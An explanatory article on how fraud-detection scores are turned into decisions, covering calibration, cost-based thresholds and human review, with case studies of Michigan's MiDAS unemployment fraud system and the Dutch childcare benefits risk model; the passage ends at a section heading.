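# Fraud scores and the people who act on them

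## From a probability to a decision

Fraud detection means finding the few fraudulent cases among large numbers of payments, orders or benefit claims. Banks, online shops and public agencies handle far more cases than their staff could read, so many of them first sort the cases with a statistical model. The model uses the organisation's records about a case to produce a fraud score, a number usually between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the case is to be fraudulent. A person or a rule then has to turn the score into a decision to approve, refuse or investigate the case, which requires information that the score does not contain.

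Suppose a new customer at an online shop wants goods sent to an address other than the one on the card, and the shop's model gives the order a score of 0.2. The shop can ship the goods, cancel the order, or have an employee look into it first. The order is probably honest, but a one in five chance of fraud is very high for a shop. The decision also depends on the price of the goods, the profit on them, and the chance that an honest customer will come back after being refused, none of which the score provides.

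### How a classifier arrives at 0.2

The model is a classifier, a program that uses patterns in past cases to sort new ones into classes, here fraudulent and legitimate. Its developers start with a table of past orders. Each row holds what the shop knew at the time, such as the amount, the hour, the device and the recent purchases on the same card, and a label for how the order turned out. A training procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In logistic regression, a simple and common method, those numbers are weights. The classifier multiplies each fact by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. It scores new orders with the same calculation.

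The fraud labels in training data can be wrong or missing. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how a real card-payment system gets its labels. Investigators phone cardholders about the few alerts they have time for, and mark each payment genuine or fraudulent. Cardholders dispute other payments, sometimes long afterwards. Any payment that nobody has disputed after a set period, such as a month, enters the training data as genuine, so that label often means only that nobody complained. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) points out that a shop can discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it did not decline the purchase. This problem is called selective labels, because the true outcome becomes known only for cases treated in a certain way.

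A score of 0.2 means that about 20% of orders with similar input data should turn out to be fraudulent, although any single order is either fraudulent or legitimate. The score does not measure how serious the fraud would be or explain why the order might be fraudulent. It also depends on the data the classifier received. A two-minute call to the customer might move a sensible person's estimate close to 0 or 1, but the classifier had no information from such a call.

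Every score depends on a base rate, the share of all cases in a group that are fraudulent. In the public set of card payments used in Probabl's tutorial *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, 492 of 284,807 payments, or 0.17%, were fraudulent. At rates that low, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. For example, a detector that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate payments would, out of 100,000 payments, catch 153 of the 170 frauds but also flag about 998 legitimate payments. Roughly 13% of the flagged payments would be fraudulent.

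A score that is accurate for one population may be inaccurate for another because the base rate of fraud can differ. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a formula for converting the probability, assuming that frauds look the same in both populations, that legitimate orders do too, and that only the base rate differs. If an order has a 20% probability of being fraudulent in a shop where 1% of orders are fraudulent, the same evidence gives a probability of about 2.4% in a shop where 0.1% are.

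A score of 0.2 can be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of cases with that score turn out to be fraud, and likewise for every other score. A classifier can rank cases well without being calibrated. If a programmer halves every score from a calibrated classifier, the cases stay in the same order and any test of ranking gives the same result, but the scores are now too low to be correct probabilities.

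### Approve, review or refuse

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, describe a process common among online retailers. Software approves orders with very low scores, refuses those with very high ones, and sends the rest to people. Each cut-off is a threshold, a score above which a rule triggers an action, and the range between the two is the review band. A reviewer (called an analyst at banks and shops, and a caseworker at benefit agencies) examines each order in that band. Reviewers see the addresses, goods, device and card history, and can approve, refuse or escalate. Escalating means passing the case to a senior colleague or gathering more evidence, perhaps by contacting the customer.

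People review only a small share of transactions. Leitão and colleagues use 5% as an example for an online merchant. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) proposes the same two-threshold scheme for fraud, medical scans and content moderation, so that experts spend their time on borderline cases.

Some teams set no threshold in advance. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues model investigators as working each day from a ranked list and checking the *k* riskiest payments, where *k* is as many as they can manage. The cut-off is then the score of the last payment they have time to check. Such a team can work with scores that only rank payments, but calibration starts to matter when somebody wants to multiply the score by an amount of money.

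A false positive is a legitimate order treated as fraud, and a false negative is a fraudulent order let through. For the merchant in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, a false negative leads the real cardholder to dispute the charge, and the merchant refunds the money, loses the goods and pays a surcharge to the card processor. A reputation for lax checks can also attract more fraudsters, and a high fraud rate can bring penalties. After a false positive, the merchant could lose the sale and the customer's spending in later years, though the customer may pay another way instead.

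### The cost rule

Write *p* for the probability that an order is fraudulent, *L* for the loss from approving a fraud and *C* for the loss from refusing a legitimate order. Count a correct decision as costing nothing. If the shop approves, it loses *L* with probability *p*, so its expected loss, the average over many such orders, is *pL*. If it refuses, it loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, and its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

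(1 − *p*)*C* < *pL*

which rearranges to *C* < *p*(*C* + *L*), and so to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold, and the score does not appear in it. Here is the rule applied to two orders, each with a calibrated score of 0.2:

| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from approving a fraud, *L* | €40 | €900 |
| Loss from refusing a legitimate order, *C* | €40 | €100 |
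| Threshold, *C* / (*C* + *L*) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss if approved | €8 | €180 |
| Expected loss if refused | €32 | €80 |
| Cheaper action | Approve | Refuse |

The large order is four times as likely to be honest as fraudulent, but if the shop can only approve or refuse it, refusing is still the better choice. Elkan pointed out in 2001 that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Much standard software uses a cut-off of 0.5 by default, but *C* / (*C* + *L*) equals 0.5 only when the two errors cost the same.

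Other ways of counting costs give other thresholds. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the bank acts on a suspicion by investigating the payment and contacting the cardholder, at a fixed cost *c* whether or not the suspicion proves right. A missed fraud costs the full amount *A*. The threshold then shrinks to *c*/*A*. With a €10 investigation and a €1,000 payment it is 1%, so a payment with a 10% chance of fraud is well worth investigating, because ignoring it has an expected loss of €100. In Elkan's illustrative table, the bank earns 2% on a legitimate payment, loses $20 by refusing one, and gains $20 by refusing a fraud, because that may prevent further fraud. These figures give a threshold of about 23% for a $50 payment and just under 4% for a $1,000 one.

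Probabl tested several policies on half of the card data described above, assuming a 2% commission, a €10 cost for refusing a legitimate payment, and a loss of the amount plus €20 for accepting a fraud. Under these assumptions, the best threshold for refusing a payment falls from about 0.33 for the smallest payments to 0.02 for the largest. Accepting everything earned €216,525, and perfect foresight would have earned €251,032. A logistic regression with the default threshold of 0.5 earned €235,235. Recalibrating its scores and varying the threshold with the amount raised that to €238,588. Most of the gain therefore came from using a classifier at all, while recalibration and the varying threshold added about €3,400 on a test set that represents one day of payments. That half of the data held only 246 frauds, so the ranking of the better policies could easily change on another sample.

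Amazon uses a version of the cost rule in production to choose between passing an order and sending it to an investigator. The rule, described in *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026), takes into account the order's price and fraud probability, the profit margin, the investigator's time and "friction", meaning the harm to the shop's relationship with an honest customer it investigates. *FraudFox* rejects simply multiplying price by fraud probability because that would send almost every expensive order to investigation and delay honest customers who spend a lot. On a chart of score against price, the boundary between passing and investigating is a hyperbola, and the score that triggers an investigation falls as the price rises.

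A static calculation of the boundary does not account for fraudsters probing the system. Butler and colleagues expect fraudulent orders to gather just below the boundary, wherever it lies. When FraudFox updates itself, it therefore gives extra weight to newly labelled orders close to the boundary.

The cost figures are often guesses, and the decision can depend on them even after a shop has spent months refining its classifier. If the customer behind the large order turns out to be a regular, a wrongful refusal might cost €300 instead of €100. The threshold would then rise from 0.1 to 0.25, and the same order with the same score should go through.

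### What a review is worth

So far the shop could only accept or refuse an order. Now suppose it can also buy a review for €10, and that the reviewer is always right. Without a review, the shop chooses the option with the lower expected loss, which is the smaller of *pL* and (1 − *p*)*C*. A perfect review removes that loss, so it is worth that amount. For the small order that is €8, which is less than the review costs. For the large order it is €80, so reviewing it leaves the shop €70 better off on average than refusing it.

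The same reasoning gives the review band. A perfect review at price *k* is worth buying when both *pL* and (1 − *p*)*C* exceed *k*, so *p* must lie between *k*/*L* and 1 − *k*/*C*. The lower edge is the threshold that Höppner and colleagues derived for investigating a payment. For the small order the band runs from 0.25 to 0.75, and for the large one it runs from about 0.01 to 0.9, nearly the whole scale. A shop that applies one fixed band to all its orders will pay to review small orders that are not worth checking and approve large orders that should have been reviewed.

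Real reviewers make mistakes. Let *m* be the share of frauds that a reviewer approves and *f* the share of legitimate orders that the reviewer refuses. The expected cost of a review is then

*k* + *pmL* + (1 − *p*)*fC*

and the review is worth buying only if this comes to less than the cheaper gamble. The professional analysts whom Amarasinghe and colleagues tested caught about 49% of frauds and refused 12% of legitimate orders when they had the score in front of them. Put those rates into the large order and the review costs about €111: €10 for the reviewer's time, €92 for missed frauds and just under €10 for wrongful refusals. Outright refusal costs €80. With a reviewer like that, the review that looked like a bargain is worse than no review.

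The rates do not apply exactly here, because those analysts worked on orders that were hard for the classifier and could escalate the ones they doubted. But the calculation shows that if wrongful refusals stay at 12%, a reviewer has to catch about two thirds of the frauds among orders like the large one to justify the €10. The benefit of a review also depends on what the shop would do without it. Approving the large order has an expected loss of €180, so a shop that never refuses orders outright would still gain from the same fallible reviewer.

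Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proved a similar result for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Let *q* be the probability that the software has read a field correctly, *c* the cost of a review, *L* the loss from an error and *r* the chance that an error remains after review. Review is better than immediate acceptance only when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. If the right-hand side is zero or less, review is never the better choice, however doubtful the reading. The paper contains no measurements, but its practical advice also applies to fraud. To know whether review improves results, an organisation should record how often reviewers correct the software's errors, how often they accept them, and how often they change correct output to something wrong.

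Reviewers' time is also limited, which affects which cases they should see. Compare the large order at 0.2 with another order like the small one, but with a score of 0.5, the most uncertain score possible. A perfect review of the second order saves €20 and costs €10, for a net gain of €10, compared with €70 for the large order. If the team has time for only one case, it should review the large order, even though the classifier is less uncertain about it. For a busy team, a review therefore costs more than the reviewer's wages, because each case pushes another out of the queue.

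### When a raw score of 0.5 means one per cent

This arithmetic assumes that a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of fraud, but a common training practice breaks that assumption. Frauds are so rare that a classifier can reach high accuracy by labelling everything legitimate. Developers often respond by undersampling, which means keeping every fraud and randomly discarding most of the legitimate cases. The classifier then learns from data in which fraud is more common than it really is, so its scores overstate the probability of fraud.

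Suppose the developers kept 1% of the legitimate orders, and look at 200 orders in the thinned data with a raw score of 0.5. About 100 are fraudulent and 100 legitimate. But each of those legitimate orders stands for a hundred in the full data. The true mix is 100 frauds among 10,100 orders, just under 1%. In general, if *b* is the share of legitimate cases that the developers kept and *s* is the raw score, the true probability is

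*p* = *bs* / (*bs* + 1 − *s*).

In *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi derived this correction from Bayes' rule. With *b* = 0.01, a raw score of 0.9 corresponds to a fraud probability of about 8%, and a raw score of 0.99 to only about 50%.

If the large order's 0.2 was a raw score from a classifier trained this way, the true probability of fraud is about 0.25%. Approving the order then has an expected loss of a little over €2, so the shop should ship the goods without paying for a review. The same displayed score of 0.2 can therefore justify refusing, reviewing or approving the order, depending on whether a reviewer is available and on how the classifier was trained, which the screen would not show.

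The mistake is easy to miss because the correction never changes the order of the true probabilities. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured how undersampling affected calibration on five public datasets, none of them about fraud. Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.052 to 0.186. F1, a standard measure of how well a classifier picks out the rare class, also rose slightly, so a developer watching only F1 would have seen an improvement. On the most imbalanced dataset the calibration error reached 0.395, though a control experiment suggested that the main cause there was the tiny training set of about 50 cases left after undersampling.

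The formula applies only when the developers' sole change to the data was to remove legitimate cases at random. A popular alternative, SMOTE, creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. This changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are, and Liu found that the formula then no longer works. Developers can fix this by recalibrating, which means setting aside some cases with known outcomes and fitting a simple curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. In Liu's tests, this cut the calibration error of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021. Elkan advised avoiding the problem by training on the unaltered data and bringing in the costs afterwards.

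Poor calibration can lead to bad decisions even when the costs are chosen correctly. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports tests, outside fraud, in which a wrong automatic action cost as much as ten reviews. With calibrated scores, the theoretical threshold led to a cost of 0.248 reviews per item, close to the 0.234 achieved by a threshold fitted to the data. With one poorly calibrated model, the same threshold led to a cost of 0.99 reviews per item, about as much as sending every item to a person. Standard recalibration reduced that only to 0.79.

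### What a scorer lacks

Unlike a classifier, which has only a formula and an output, a decision-maker has a goal with downsides to weigh, a set of possible actions, ways to seek more evidence, the authority to act, and a duty to answer for the result.

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) separate prediction, which estimates the state of the world, from judgment, which works out what each action would be worth in each state. Their example is card fraud. A bank that knew for certain whether a payment was fraudulent would hardly need judgment, because the right action would be obvious. If the bank is unsure, it has to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief, and finding that out takes time and effort. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can do this, which is too strong as a general claim because software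 can estimate some of these losses from records, for instance by counting how many refused customers never return. Someone still has to choose whether *C* should include the customer's embarrassment and inconvenience or only the shop's lost profit.

The best response to an order depends as much on the available actions as on their costs. Siyu Zhang, who works on fraud risk in consumer payments, told the Ritz Herald that an extra verification step sometimes makes more sense than declining a payment. Adding that option can change the best response to an order even if its score stays at 0.2. The same thing happened with the two orders above, when a €10 review replaced the refusal.

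A reviewer can add most by seeking evidence. The classifier works from a fixed list of inputs, while a person can notice that the delivery address is a hospital, look up the customer's earlier orders, or make a phone call. Reviewers can do this only if the organisation gives them the time and access. If they see only the fields the classifier uses, they are scoring the same data again, more slowly.

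Authority is separate from accuracy, and Deng (2026) builds a method on the difference in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* In the usual setting with two thresholds, Deng asks when a fraud team has enough recent evidence to let software approve or block payments by itself. Deng first proves that past data alone can never settle the question, because the outcomes of today's payments have not arrived yet. Unless the team assumes something about how fast fraud can change, the same records are compatible with every current automatic action being right and with every one being wrong.

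Deng's procedure has people check a random sample of the cases that software would otherwise handle. It uses those checks to compute an upper bound on the error rate, then adds an allowance for change that grows as the evidence ages. Software may act only in score ranges where the total stays below a limit the organisation set in advance. Reviewers handle everything else. In simulations on three public datasets, with no allowance for change, the method automated 84%, 67% and 81% of cases. Reviewers still handled 24%, 46% and 43% of cases, because they also did the random checks.

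Answering for the result means being able to give the refused customer a reason, reverse a mistake and bear the consequences. In practice this takes a named person or team, the power to override the machine, and a log of who did what, when and why, as Lonkar proposes for document review. A score of 0.2 alone provides none of this, and it doesn't show which costs made 0.2 too high.

One line of code can turn a fraud classifier into an automated decision-maker. Suppose a programmer at the shop writes a rule that cancels any order with a score above 0.1. The classifier still computes the same score from the same inputs, but the shop now acts on that score automatically. Whoever picked 0.1 has set the relative costs of missed fraud and wrongly cancelled orders for every future order, large or small. The rule also makes cancellation the only response to suspicion, so no one looks for further evidence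 about an individual order. When such a rule has real effects on a person and no human is meaningfully involved, the outcome is an automated decision, a category with its own legal tests.

A decision can also be automatic without a classifier. In the card system that Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe, hand-written rules block some payments within milliseconds, before any learned score exists. The classifier scores payments that have already gone through, and its highest scores produce alerts. Investigators check those alerts with the cardholder and immediately block any card that proves to be compromised. If the same classifier scored payments before they went through and could refuse them, it would be making decisions rather than advising investigators, and the system would lose a source of correction. At present, when a payment is wrongly flagged, an investigator phones the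 cardholder and the payment enters the training data labelled "genuine". A wrongly refused payment would be recorded only as a refusal, and nobody could distinguish it from a prevented fraud without checking a sample of the refusals.

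## Michigan's unemployment system, which found fraud without a reviewer

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software decide whether people had obtained jobless benefits by fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, could take a case from a mismatch in the records to a fraud finding, a penalty and a seized tax refund without anyone at the agency reading the file. It largely applied fixed rules, which the agency wrote as "logic trees" of branching if-then conditions, and did not give anyone a probability of fraud to weigh.

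Much of the public evidence comes from a lawsuit that several claimants brought in 2017 against agency staff and contractors. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in his December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. Judge Alice Batchelder described it again in her dissent from *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. No jury had heard the evidence, and Batchelder had to read disputed facts in the claimants' favour, but the two judges in the majority agreed with her about many of the system's defects.

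### From a mismatch to a debt

Some cases began when a former employer objected to a claim, for example by saying that the worker had quit. According to Batchelder, the agency accepted such objections without question. Other cases began when MiDAS compared a person's benefits with their taxable wages. The agency had quarterly wage figures but paid benefits weekly, so the software divided each quarter's wages by 13 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every week.

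Batchelder gives the example of a woman who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS would assign her $100 for every week of the quarter, so her January benefits would look improper even though she earned nothing that month. One claimant in the lawsuit received a notice listing her wages as $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014.

MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire. The form did not explain what had raised the suspicion or warn that the agency would treat silence as fraud. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and then "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?" The reply to that second question settled the case:

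| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| I needed the money; someone else reported for me; someone else filed my claim | Fraud |
| I had not yet received my pay; I reported net pay instead of gross; I did not understand how to report; I thought my employer reported for me | Overpayment by mistake, which the person must repay |
| Other | The case leaves the automatic process |
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |

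Anyone who believed they had qualified for the benefits had to choose "Other". MiDAS ignored a written explanation that came with any different answer. It also ignored a "No" to the question about intent, so a person who denied lying and ticked "I needed the money" still received a fraud finding. Lawson noted that MiDAS had no programming to determine whether someone had meant to mislead the agency.

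According to Lawson, people who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. Batchelder quotes a form that gave people 10 days from the mailing date, including the time their reply spent in the post. She also cites a US Department of Labor investigation, which concluded that most of the automatic fraud findings resulted from a failure to respond.

People had many innocent reasons for not responding. MiDAS searched back through six years of claims, so it contacted people who had long since found work or moved. It sent letters to the address on file, and the agency did not follow up on the thousands that came back undelivered. People who had opted for electronic contact received a generic email telling them to check an account that many no longer used.

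After a fraud finding, MiDAS sent the claimant a letter demanding repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, with interest at 1% a month. Patti Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, faced a penalty of $28,380 on benefits of $7,095. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but state auditors later found that more than 90% of calls to the phone number on the letters went unanswered. If a claimant neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS arranged for the tax authorities to divert their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

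### How many findings survived a second look

The agency began re-examining its fraud findings with the US Department of Labor in 2016. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases. Reviewers checked 22,427 of them, fewer than half, and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (March 2021), Judge Lawson wrote that the claimants' lawyers had taken the 93% figure from news articles. He also wrote that the state had never produced the Auditor General's report to which people have often attributed it.

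The agency's final figures, from August 2017, are a better guide. They appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), a statement by its parent body, and cover every fraud finding from the period that the claimant had not appealed:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
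| By computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That is about 44,000 reversals. Claimants had already taken another 4,955 cases through the appeals process. Adding those to the table gives 67,739 findings, one fewer than the total the state gave the district court.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency explained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. A mismatch between a claimant's figures and an employer's can show that somebody made an error, but a fraud finding also requires evidence that the person meant to deceive. Northern Express describes a claimant whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures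 did not match, MiDAS recorded fraud, and it took her a year and a half to clear her name.

The reversal rates measure how often the agency could not support its accusation, which is slightly different from how often the accused person was honest. An interim statement from May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding rested on averaged quarterly wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do, so some findings of real fraud may have been reversed too.

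Even so, only about 15% of the computer-only findings stood. The system treated each of them as proven, but someone who knew only that MiDAS had recorded fraud in one of these cases should have put the probability of fraud at about 0.15, lower than the score of the doubtful online order in the previous section.

### What the investigators changed

The findings were unreliable even when they had gone to an investigator, and the agency had to withdraw 44% of those. One likely reason is that staff could apply the same logic trees as the software, so an examiner following a rule that silence means fraud would reach the same result as the computer.

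The case of another plaintiff, Michelle Davison, shows how this could happen. Employees' names appear beside all but one step in the relevant part of her file. The agency mailed a questionnaire to an old address and received no reply, and its first notice came back undelivered. Davison then called about her online account and gave a new address. Nobody sent the questionnaire again, and about two weeks later the agency issued a fraud finding. She won a late appeal in 2017.

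The error rate in the table is roughly half as high for investigators' cases, but this doesn't establish that the investigators caused the difference, because the agency did not assign cases to software or staff at random. Choosing "Other" took a case out of the automatic process, while not replying kept it in, so investigators may have seen more people who had replied and fewer who had never received the form. Their cases may also have involved stronger evidence of fraud.

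The count also leaves out every case that an investigator dismissed, because the agency reviewed only findings of fraud. If investigators cleared many people correctly, their overall record was better than 44% suggests. The review also did not cover fraud that staff or software missed.

It was also uncertain which cases had involved staff. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, but by August it counted 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. During the lawsuit, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against one plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk. But the file showed changes made within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and marked "batch", the label for automatic processing.

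To measure what investigators contributed, the agency would have had to assign similar cases at random to investigators or the software. A simpler precaution would have been for people to check a random sample of the automatic findings from the start, as Deng proposes for payment fraud. With an error rate near 85%, a few dozen careful checks would have revealed the problem.

### The work that nobody did

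In 15% of the interim reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something it had not known. In another 7.5%, information that had arrived after the decision was already on file. A reviewer who telephoned first and waited for late documents could have avoided some of these fraud findings. In 5% of the reversals, there had been no overpayment, so the claimant could not have obtained one by fraud.

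A reviewer could also have separated error from intent by asking the employer for weekly wages, comparing them with what the person reported, and considering whether a mistake would explain the difference. Someone who reports take-home pay instead of gross pay produces a mismatch every week, but that pattern suggests a misunderstanding. Persistent false statements after a clear warning would suggest intent.

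A reviewer should have checked that the notice arrived before counting a failure to respond against anyone. In Davison's case, the agency had both the returned envelope and the new address. This work requires the freedom to depart from the logic tree, but it doesn't require a more accurate fraud score. A reviewer who receives a score without reasons, as in the Dutch childcare benefits system, may not have enough information to begin.

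CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy the agency hired, had suggested that MiDAS should only recommend decisions and that an examiner should review them. But an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been less work than objecting. The consultancy also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh. It devised the policy of spreading wages over weeks for cases in which neither employer nor claimant supplied usable figures.

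### The state's defence and what followed

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against using the logic trees for fraud. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, defended automatic decisions as lawful. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system could not make a fraud finding, which required a complete investigation. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. The department formally found a violation that November.

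She had already switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015. She said employees had alerted her to fraud findings over matters such as late filing. Lawson found no evidence that she had acted under federal orders, because the earliest correspondence on the subject in the court record dates from September.

In court, state officials argued that the forms were clear and that claimants could have had a full hearing before losing any money. Lawson rejected this argument in 2021 because the questionnaire did not tell people what they had to answer. By then, two plaintiffs had admitted fraud in settlements with the agency. He let their claims continue because people who commit fraud are still entitled to a fair process.

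The Sixth Circuit reversed part of that ruling in June 2023 and granted Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity. The majority held that no earlier case had clearly established that the forms were unconstitutional, given that these four plaintiffs had lost money only months or years after the notices, with several chances to appeal in between. It did not decide whether the forms were constitutional, but it called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and said it made no sense to let a computer program make findings that depend on intent. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

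Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud findings in Michigan, and a later state law prohibits findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. To settle an earlier federal lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the old cases. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) also lists promises to use clearer forms and not to collect while an appeal is pending. Julia Dale, a later director of the agency, wrote to the state's auditors that work had begun in 2022 on a $78 million replacement for MiDAS (Dale, 2023).

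Compensation took longer and reached fewer people. A class action in the state courts, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court reduced the number of people who could claim, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). In July 2022 the same court ruled that people the state had falsely accused could seek money from it, MIRS News reported. The parties announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, with payments due within weeks, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The agency's fraud review had covered the cases of 49,910 people, while more than 3,000 were to share the settlement, according to Pitt Law's *Bauserman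 Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, a notice from the claimants' lawyers.

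## The Dutch childcare benefits model, which gave reviewers no reasons

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a statistical model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check by hand. Michigan's software could accuse people without anyone reading the file, whereas in the Netherlands a caseworker examined each selected application and could contact the parents. But the caseworker did not know why the model had selected the application. In these years the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The scandal became public in 2018 and led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021.

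Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), low-income households could receive up to 96% of their costs and high-income households a third. The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance, works out the exact entitlement later and reclaims any excess.

### How the model selected applications

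*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report completed by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) in July 2020, gives the most detailed account of the model. The benefits office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The result was a scorecard, a table that gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the day-care centre. The points for an application added up to a risk score between 0 and 1, and only an application with points on several indicators could score high.

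Officials described the model as self-learning, meaning they kept adding new examples and retraining it. The data protection authority obtained eight scorecards dating from March 2016 to April 2019, and some indicators appeared or disappeared over that period.

The model scored each month's applications together. Low-scoring ones went through automatically, and the 100 with the highest scores went to caseworkers. The benefits office also gave another version of the rule, in which staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below that. Under either version, the cut-off depended partly on how many cases staff could handle.

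The score estimated the risk that an application was incorrect, not the risk of fraud. The director of the benefits office said the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments later. Amnesty International nevertheless calls the model a form of fraud monitoring, because the tax authority's 2016 policy documents described such checks as a way to find both errors and abuse. A high score showed a caseworker only that the application resembled earlier incorrect ones, many of which could have been honest mistakes.

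A high score could affect a family before anyone had looked at the file. Amnesty International writes that selection immediately suspended payments, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says only that it could delay payment of the new amount, usually while the office asked for documents. The family received any arrears once a caseworker had approved the application. Even if the arrears came later, a family with a childcare bill of €1,000 a month and a 96% refund would have to find an extra €1,920 to get through two months without the benefit.

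### Checking a file without knowing what to look for

Caseworkers could check the data in the file, phone the parents, write to them for evidence or invite them to the office. But Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced a score. The tax authority confirmed in writing that its caseworkers did not know why the system had selected a case.

Suppose an application scored high mainly because the day-care centre was far from the family's home. A caseworker who knew this could ask where the parents worked, and might learn that the centre was next door to the mother's office. Without knowing the reason for the score, the caseworker has to check the contract, the hours, the payments, the income and the right of residence. A search this broad takes longer and is more likely to turn up a defect unrelated to the score, such as a missing signature.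 The caseworker might then wrongly conclude that the defect confirmed the score.

Without reasons, reviewers also could not see that the model used a discriminatory input. Until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The May 2018 scorecard gives 8 points for one value of this field and minus 1 for the other. The 8 points presumably went to applicants without Dutch citizenship, since the director said that not being Dutch raised the risk score. Applicants whose nationality was missing or unknown also received 8 points.

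Caseworkers could see an applicant's nationality in the file, and they needed it to check whether the applicant was entitled to the benefit. But they could not see that the score already reflected it, so they might count it again. Suppose foreign citizenship doubles the estimated odds of an error, and a calibrated model that accounts for this produces a score of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. A caseworker who notices the nationality and doubles the odds again gets 1 to 2, or a probability of about 0.33, without having learned anything new.

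The indicator was also a poor guide to who qualified. If they met the other conditions, citizens of other EU countries were eligible when registered with a Dutch municipality, and people from outside the EU when they had a valid residence permit. The model gave these people the same extra points as foreigners who had no right to the benefit. A caseworker who knew that citizenship had raised the score could have checked the registration or permit and disregarded the points.

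An explanation of the score would have been less useful for telling careless parents from dishonest ones. It might have pointed the caseworker to the childcare contract, but it could not have shown why a signature was missing. To find out, the caseworker would have had to ask the parents and check that the child had attended and the parents had paid. The caseworker would also have needed the authority to treat an honest mistake differently from fraud. In practice, Amnesty International writes, caseworkers could label parents as fraudsters however minor the error.

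Parents who asked what was wrong with their application or which documents were missing often received no answer. The tax authority consistently refused to explain its decisions. Even if it had been willing, its caseworkers could not have told parents why the model had selected them. Whether reasons lead to better decisions is a separate question, which researchers have tested with analysts at an online shop.

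Article 22 of the EU's data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the article did not apply to the model, because staff reviewed the selected applications by hand. It concluded this even though it had found that the model gave those staff no reasons.

### Small errors and full repayment

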